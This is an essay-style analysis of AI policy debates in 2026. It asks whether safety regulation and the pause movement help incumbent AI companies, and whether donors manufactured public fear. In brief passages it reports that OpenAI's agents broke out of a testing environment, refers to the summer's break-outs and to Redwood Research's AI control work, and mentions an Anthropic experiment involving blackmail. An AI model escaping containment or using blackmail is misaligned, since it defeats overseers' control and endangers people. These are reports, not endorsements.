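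Alvero and colleagues then simulated the industry with and without these costs. The biggest banks faced the strictest rules, yet their share of the market grew, because medium-sized banks limited their own growth and fewer small banks opened. This is good evidence for part of Andreessen's story. The researchers add that their results do not show that Dodd-Frank made the too-big-to-fail problem worse, since they did not model how the rules affected the risks that big banks take.

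Other research on the $10 billion line is mixed. A researcher told Knowledge at Wharton that banks might buy other banks to spread the new costs over more assets. Economists at the New York Fed, writing on its blog Liberty Street Economics, think that rules tied to size can "lean against size" by discouraging banks from growing.

Dodd-Frank probably helped the largest banks against smaller ones, though its costs look too small to explain much of the largest banks' growth. The evidence that the law was "co-opted" is weaker, because an industry that had got the law it wanted would have had little reason to exaggerate the law's costs and lobby against it.

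### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Invented numbers make the economic argument behind the charge easy to see. Suppose an AI law costs every developer, regardless of size, $5 million a year for lawyers, testing and paperwork, and legislators then exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost without exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
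| Start-up | $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |
| Medium-sized firm | $510 million | About 1% | About 1% |
| Giant | $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the exemption, the burden relative to revenue is 500 times as heavy for the start-up as for the large company. A large company might be willing to pay $5 million to eliminate such a competitor. With the exemption, the start-up pays nothing, so the large company gains no advantage over it.

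The exemption also creates what Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, a paper on financial rules, calls a compliance cliff. If the medium-sized firm earns 10% of its revenue before the cost of the law, it makes $49 million on revenue of $490 million. At $510 million it makes $51 million but spends $5 million of that on compliance, which leaves $46 million. It would need revenue of more than $540 million to earn more than it did at $490 million. Founders who hope to build a very large company will take the cliff into account from the start, as will their investors. Still, it is a much lower barrier than a compliance cost equal to a quarter of a start-up's revenue.

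### A licence, a transparency law and a halt

Andreessen's argument is strongest against licensing. If a developer needs government permission before training or selling a model, it must pay for the application and wait for an answer. A large company can cover the fee and withstand the delay, and it employs the experts whom officials will consult about licensing tests. Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI systems three weeks before Andreessen published his essay. Legislators could exempt small developers, but Yandle noted that regulators prefer uniform rules because these are simple to enforce.

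Transparency laws are much less threatening to start-ups. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that it applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a safety framework that describes how they manage severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks, but only from developers above the same revenue threshold. It protects whistleblowers and allows 15 days for incident reports. Garry Tan's worry that small companies cannot absorb the cost of safety rules therefore hardly applies to either law. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the act covers, which may be too little to deter anyone.

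A halt to frontier training, which the activists themselves demand, would stop the incumbents from building the products their investors are counting on. But they could keep selling their existing models, and they would save the enormous cost of training the next ones. Whether they also kept their lead would depend on how the treaty defined the halt. A treaty that banned only models more powerful than the best existing one would let a rival six months behind catch up in about six months, while one that froze every developer at its current level would preserve the lead for as long as the halt lasted.

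An activist who wants to avoid helping the incumbents should therefore prefer a ceiling to a freeze. But if a pause ends when someone proves that more powerful systems are safe, an official has to accept the proof. That approval amounts to a licence, so activists would still face Andreessen's objection when the pause ended.

### Who lobbied for the state laws

If the capture theory is right, the largest developers should want safety laws and the smaller ones should resist them. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. In New York, a political committee with money from Andreessen's firm and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

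An accelerationist can explain Anthropic's support by pointing out that the company already published a safety framework, so the law required little new from it and obliged its rivals to publish one too. Activists take OpenAI's and Meta's opposition as a sign that these companies expected the laws to restrain them. This reading fits more of the evidence, because two of the three companies fought a law that supposedly protected them. But the capture theory doesn't require every incumbent to support a law, and a company may oppose one state's law because it hopes for a weaker national one.

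### The controls of June 2026

The American government's strongest intervention in AI so far came through an executive order and export controls rather than a safety law. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the national security law publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

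For an accelerationist, this is close to what Verdon feared. Officials decide behind closed doors which models the public may use, and a company with friends in Washington could expect better treatment than one without. An activist might notice instead that a government can stop a model at short notice, which opponents of a pause often call impractical, and that the burden fell on a leading company. In either reading, the street movement plays little part. An administration hostile to "doomers" imposed the controls three months before Coxon's resignation drew attention to the movement.

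### The companies ask to slow down

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

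Sacks answered the next day. He told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also rejected any approval process that would replace product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. The blogger Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Amodei's talk of the frontier "functions like a moat".

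The charge has some merit. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back new products, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would let developers do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Those terms would also suit a company that supported regulation for profit. Defenders usually reply that only an agreement can work, because a company that slows down alone will lose ground to less careful rivals. That may well be true, but a cartel would also use this argument to justify itself.

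Critics of the companies on the other side of the debate share much of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

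Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) makes a similar reply. The digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, wants strict regulation that avoids undermining open-source models or "entrenching the largest players", a condition Andreessen and Verdon could also endorse. Greer's position shows that campaigners can fear both AI and its makers, and can ask for laws designed to avoid regulatory capture.

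Protests at the companies' offices are weaker evidence against the charge than they seem. PauseAI has marched past OpenAI and Google, and Callender went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, so nobody could reasonably call them allies of those firms. But Yandle's Baptists disliked bootleggers too. The protests are evidence that the activists are sincere, which Andreessen already grants of his Baptists, and his argument depends instead on the law that results.

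### Anthropic's draft bill

The clearest case of an incumbent drafting AI regulation emerged in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft would require no licence for the evaluators who check AI models, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

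Accelerationists can fairly cite the draft as proof that large companies want to write the law that will govern them. But it doesn't fit Andreessen's mechanism very well. His bootleggers want strict rules that only they can afford, whereas safety advocates complained that this draft was too weak, and weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A company can capture regulation by keeping out rivals or by loosening the limits on itself, and Anthropic's critics accused it of the second. The safety advocates, whom Andreessen casts as Baptists, refused to support the draft. Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

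By the end of November, Amodei had taken a firmer position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz, a writer who takes extinction risk seriously, strongly agrees on both counts but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

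### Do the companies and the activists want the same law?

Yandle's coalition works because the Baptists and the bootleggers support the same rule. No such coalition exists on the activists' main demand. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposes a law with five elements, including audits and a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Those steps slow Anthropic down and place no burden on its competitors, so they are hard to explain as capture, unless they are a small sacrifice to help bring about a law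 that would bind everyone.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on the same day, 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase. The limits would rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. An accelerationist will suspect that the companies nearest the limit would help design the test for passing it. A pause activist will notice that Altman still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

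Activists could still help the companies without meaning to. If marchers demand a halt to AI development and executives propose milder limits, a legislator may see the limits the executives drafted as a sensible compromise. Activists can reduce that risk by saying which compromises they would reject, as safety advocates did with Anthropic's bill. If activists didn't campaign, the companies would still lobby, and fewer people would object to their proposals.

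## The argument that public fear should not steer AI policy

Legislators have more reason to resist AI companies' draft legislation when many voters are worried about AI, so public fear helps the activists. Accelerationists offer three independent reasons to discount that fear. They say that people always panic about new technology, that rich donors manufactured this particular panic, and that acting on it would mean giving up too much.

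### Earlier alarms about technology

In his 2023 a16z essay, Andreessen wrote that every technology that matters has set off a moral panic, a contagious belief that it will destroy society or the world. His examples were electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and he referred readers to Pessimists Archive, which documents such episodes. He implies that if nearly all past alarms were false, the current alarm about AI is poor evidence of danger.

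Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". He objects that panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until serious problems become harder to confront. But judging a fear to be inflated requires first estimating the danger. Calling the alarm about AI a moral panic therefore depends on a conclusion about how dangerous AI is, so it can't also be evidence for that conclusion.

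The choice of historical cases also matters, because a collection of alarms that look silly today will contain few that came true. In the 1890s, for example, doctors and newspapers warned that cycling would give women "bicycle face", a nonexistent condition whose supposed symptoms were a permanently strained expression, a clenched jaw and bulging eyes.

Leaded petrol turned out differently. In 1924, five workers died after exposure to the fuel additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and newspapers called the substance "loony gas". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban, and drivers burned leaded petrol for decades. Researchers later linked lead to lower intelligence in children and heart disease in adults. Algeria, the last country to sell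 leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

When Yandell Henderson warned about leaded gasoline, he could explain how lead would harm people and point to workers it had already killed. The doctors who warned that cycling caused "bicycle face", a strained expression, had no comparable explanation or evidence. Asking whether a warning comes with a mechanism and some evidence is more useful than counting how many earlier warnings proved wrong. The fear of AI has a proposed mechanism and some indirect evidence, and several of the people who build the technology share it.

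Suppose, though, that only one alarm in 50 proves right, and that nothing else is known about AI. The chance of disaster would then be 2%, which is low for most purposes but very high for human extinction. The historical record is also biased toward false alarms. Some people feared in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They were wrong, but if they had been right, nobody would have survived to record it.

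### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks made the best-known version of the claim that donors manufactured the fear. In November 2025 he argued on X that Americans' distrust of AI did not arise by itself, and blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. She named Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She estimated that together they had given more than $1 billion, and concluded that this was "not a grassroots movement" but a top-down one.

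Weiss-Blatt explained her arithmetic in a post on X, which the link collection *Test Information Space* reproduces. Two earlier summaries had given totals of $500 million and $883 million, without counting $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gave her about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Nearly all of the $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made in 2021, and the institute turned part of it into an endowment, according to Longterm Wiki. That gift therefore accounts for roughly half of either total.

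Even so, her total now looks low. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) put spending on AI safety research by Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, at $336 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025 alone. The bulletin's figures for all listed funders total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's $1 billion share for 2026 may include work on other catastrophes, such as pandemics. Still, Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right that a few donors supply most of a very large sum.

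### Research, media and protest

Most of the identifiable money pays for research and for training researchers. For example, TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient granted $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate when OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment in July 2026. This use of the money fits poorly with the claim that it funds propaganda, although research findings do supply material for campaigns.

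Funding for media is smaller but closer to what Sacks describes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 article *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley whose members had to devote 60% of their videos to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 views over two years, while one paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million. Grants also fund journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* complains that readers of the Guardian or Bloomberg cannot tell when a donor has paid for a story about AI. Publications could answer that complaint by disclosing the funding beside the article.

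Some of this media work aims to frighten people. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Berkeley fellows that a video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in its title, after which it reached 10 million views. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has accused an "anti-AI coalition" of testing which fears work best on the public, according to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026). Spartz's title change is a small example of what Ng describes, though advertisers and newspapers test their headlines the same way.

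AI safety protest groups receive very little money. By its own account, PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in total over its first three years. In November 2024, PauseAI US (2024) appealed for donations after receiving nothing in the main grant round of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. It had budgeted about $260,000 for salaries and at most $15,000 for events. The two groups' combined average annual budget is less than 0.1% of what the listed funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

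In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US (Future of Life Institute, *PauseAI US*, 2026). Although the sum is small, it would have covered about three quarters of the group's 2024 salary budget. PauseAI US may therefore depend heavily on one donor to pay its staff, and critics can fairly ask whether it would publicly oppose that donor.

A group can depend on a donor without astroturfing, which would require the money to produce the crowd. The closest thing to a paid protester is a volunteer receiving a stipend of €175 a month, which is too little to live on. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 for these stipends, enough for ten people for a year. Its board members are unpaid, according to PauseAI Global's *Legal Information*. Eastman called the September demonstrations manufactured, and her headline mentioned the T-shirts and marching robots, but those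 show only that somebody organised the event, which is true of nearly every protest.

Other commentary from that month questioned how spontaneous Coxon's resignation was. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* inferred from his short time at Anthropic that he had arrived intending to quit. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said a public relations firm was booking his interviews, although he had denied working with outside organisations. If the sources are right, his denial was misleading and professionals arranged some of the publicity. That would not show that his warning was false or that the people who joined PauseAI after reading it were insincere.

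### The funders' and activists' replies

Statements from AI safety funders and their staff are hard to reconcile with the claim that they are trying to start a mass panic. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work on those risks. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends the spending by arguing that government moves too slowly to build safeguards and that the companies should not regulate themselves. An Open Philanthropy employee, lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress comes from people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument is only a small part of the work. Tallinn's fund says it does not want to pay for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

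The Future of Life Institute says that it takes no money from big technology companies and that Buterin has no part in its decisions. It says Tallinn, who sits on its board, does influence its positions. Safety groups accused Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon of trying to intimidate critics after the two suggested in October 2025 that some advocates served themselves or hidden billionaires, according to Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

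The donors' investments are harder to explain away than their grants, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Mathur (2026) notes in *P(doom)* that Tallinn could make billions from Anthropic's sale of shares. Tallinn replies that he invests because he is "terrified AI will kill us all". Coefficient gives a stronger answer, which doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. It says it will by default donate its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it promotes.

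### Can donor money explain the polls?

Sacks supported his claim by saying that 83% of people in China see more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, attributes these figures to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Stanford had taken them from a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The question did not mention extinction. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents, whom it reaches online, are more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population as a whole.

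Ipsos had asked the same question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

| Country | Saw more benefits than drawbacks, late 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 83% |
| United States | 35% | 39% |
| Canada | 32% | 40% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 36% |

The gap between China and the United States was 43 points in the first survey and 44 in the second, so it hardly changed while donors spent heavily. American optimism rose slightly. Sacks could reply that it would have risen faster without the donors, as optimism did in Canada, but this would account for only a few points. He would also have to explain why the Dutch are as pessimistic as the Americans. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that optimism about AI is much lower in Western countries generally, which suggests a cause broader than a few American foundations.

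Donors who wanted to spread fear of extinction have also mostly failed to make it people's main worry. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Matthew Adelstein, the defender of effective altruism, likewise told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs. The donors may have had more effect since 2025, when they began paying for popular videos. But the best explanation for most American distrust of AI is that people dislike aspects of it the donors rarely discuss.

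### The cost of delay

The argument that delaying AI causes harm does not depend on where the public's fear came from. Andreessen expects AI to produce new medicines, help with climate change and make everyone richer, and he calls its development "a moral obligation". If he is right, each year of delay means people die of diseases that AI would have cured, and activists who call for a pause have to take those deaths into account.

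Whether a pause in AI development would save lives overall depends heavily on the size of the danger. If more advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and a pause delayed it by one year, a million more people would die. Since about eight billion people are alive, the pause would save roughly as many on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Anyone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks that a year of safety research would reduce it even slightly, should support the pause.

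Accelerationists can reasonably reply that nobody can measure a change in risk as small as one in 8,000, and that the same reasoning would delay almost any invention for which someone could imagine a fatal outcome. A pause might also fail to lower the risk, or even raise it if only careful developers stopped. The activists therefore need evidence that the danger is substantial and a plan that binds all developers. In the activists' favor, a halt to training would leave existing models in use, so society would lose only the extra benefits of later ones.

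Sacks said at Davos that America could lose the AI race because of a "fit of pessimism" and many state laws. He also called surrendering the lead to China "the biggest own goal ever", as quoted by Rude Vulture, in response to Senator Sanders's proposal for a moratorium on building data centres in the United States. The objection is strong against a halt by one country, because China would carry on.

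PauseAI wants a treaty that would also bind China, so Sacks's objection becomes a prediction that China would refuse or cheat, and the activists have to explain how inspectors would detect secret training. The prediction could be right, but it isn't a reason not to try negotiating. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) alleges that Chinese state media and foreign billionaires are helping that campaign, but even it accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over safety. Winning the race would also be worth much less if the winner could not control what it had built, so the argument about China still depends on how dangerous AI is.

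### Who pays for the opposing message

Accelerationists have rich backers as well. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including a16z and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, over 160 times what PauseAI ran on in its first three years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta has also funded super PACs and that Sacks has launched his own. The safety donors give more in total, but much of their money goes to laboratories and training programmes rather than elections.

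In his study of hostile posts on X, Tyler Johnston also tried to find out who was behind the attacks on AI safety that followed Coxon's resignation. He identified nine lines of attack. Besides the "doomer cult" accusation, they included linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

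Johnston found that much of the material came from an overlapping network with links to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He names Leading the Future, a16z, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that does not disclose its donors. But he also found that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as company hype. In January he had noticed suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to restrict chip exports to China, and he took them as a hint of coordination (Johnston, 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*).

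Johnston is not neutral, since he founded The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against misconduct by AI companies and refuses their money. He has also raised funds for it on Manifund, a platform that AI safety donors use. His method is a more serious problem than his affiliation. Without a comparison group, he can't say whether critics are more likely to have industry ties than other people who post about AI. A simultaneous spike also doesn't prove coordination, because independent critics would have reacted to the biggest AI story of the year too. A random sample of posts about AI safety would be a better test.

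Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are also promoting fear of AI, and says that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. His evidence weakens Sacks's position in one respect, because if rich backers were enough to discredit a message, the public would have to disregard the accelerationists as well.

### Should citizens decide how much risk to accept?

Activists can reply that AI companies are taking a risk with everyone's lives, and that people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in it, even if they are frightened for poor reasons. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that after Coxon's resignation, lawmakers and millions of ordinary people began to ask why companies were racing towards something their own researchers thought might be catastrophic. Much of the public anger is about power as well as danger. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs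 normies* describes a widespread view of AI executives as billionaires whom democracy barely constrains. Mathur adds that accelerationists and their opponents share assumptions about AI's future power that the public has never fully accepted.

The usual rejoinder is that voters know too little, and that people who learn about AI from videos with "murder" in the title will not judge it well. In April, the Inquirer reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, though that was before the summer's break-outs. Frightened voters can also do damage. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear reactors with public approval, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra pollution from fossil fuels was killing about 1,100 people a year.

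The German case strongly supports informing the public, but it gives less reason to ignore it. Voters are poor judges of how likely an AI disaster is, and specialists should help them with that. But an engineer or an investor has no special authority on how large a chance of disaster is worth taking for faster progress. Leaving that decision to the companies would also give it to people who profit from going ahead.

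It is less clear what the public wants done. The Politico poll found that most Americans take the risk of extinction seriously, and the Inquirer reports that most support government rules for AI. Johnston notes that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found the issue gained more prominence in one week of September than in the previous year. But a person can want rules because of job losses or scams and still oppose a halt to training. The polls therefore give legislators good grounds to regulate AI, but much weaker grounds to conclude that voters want the pause PauseAI is asking for.
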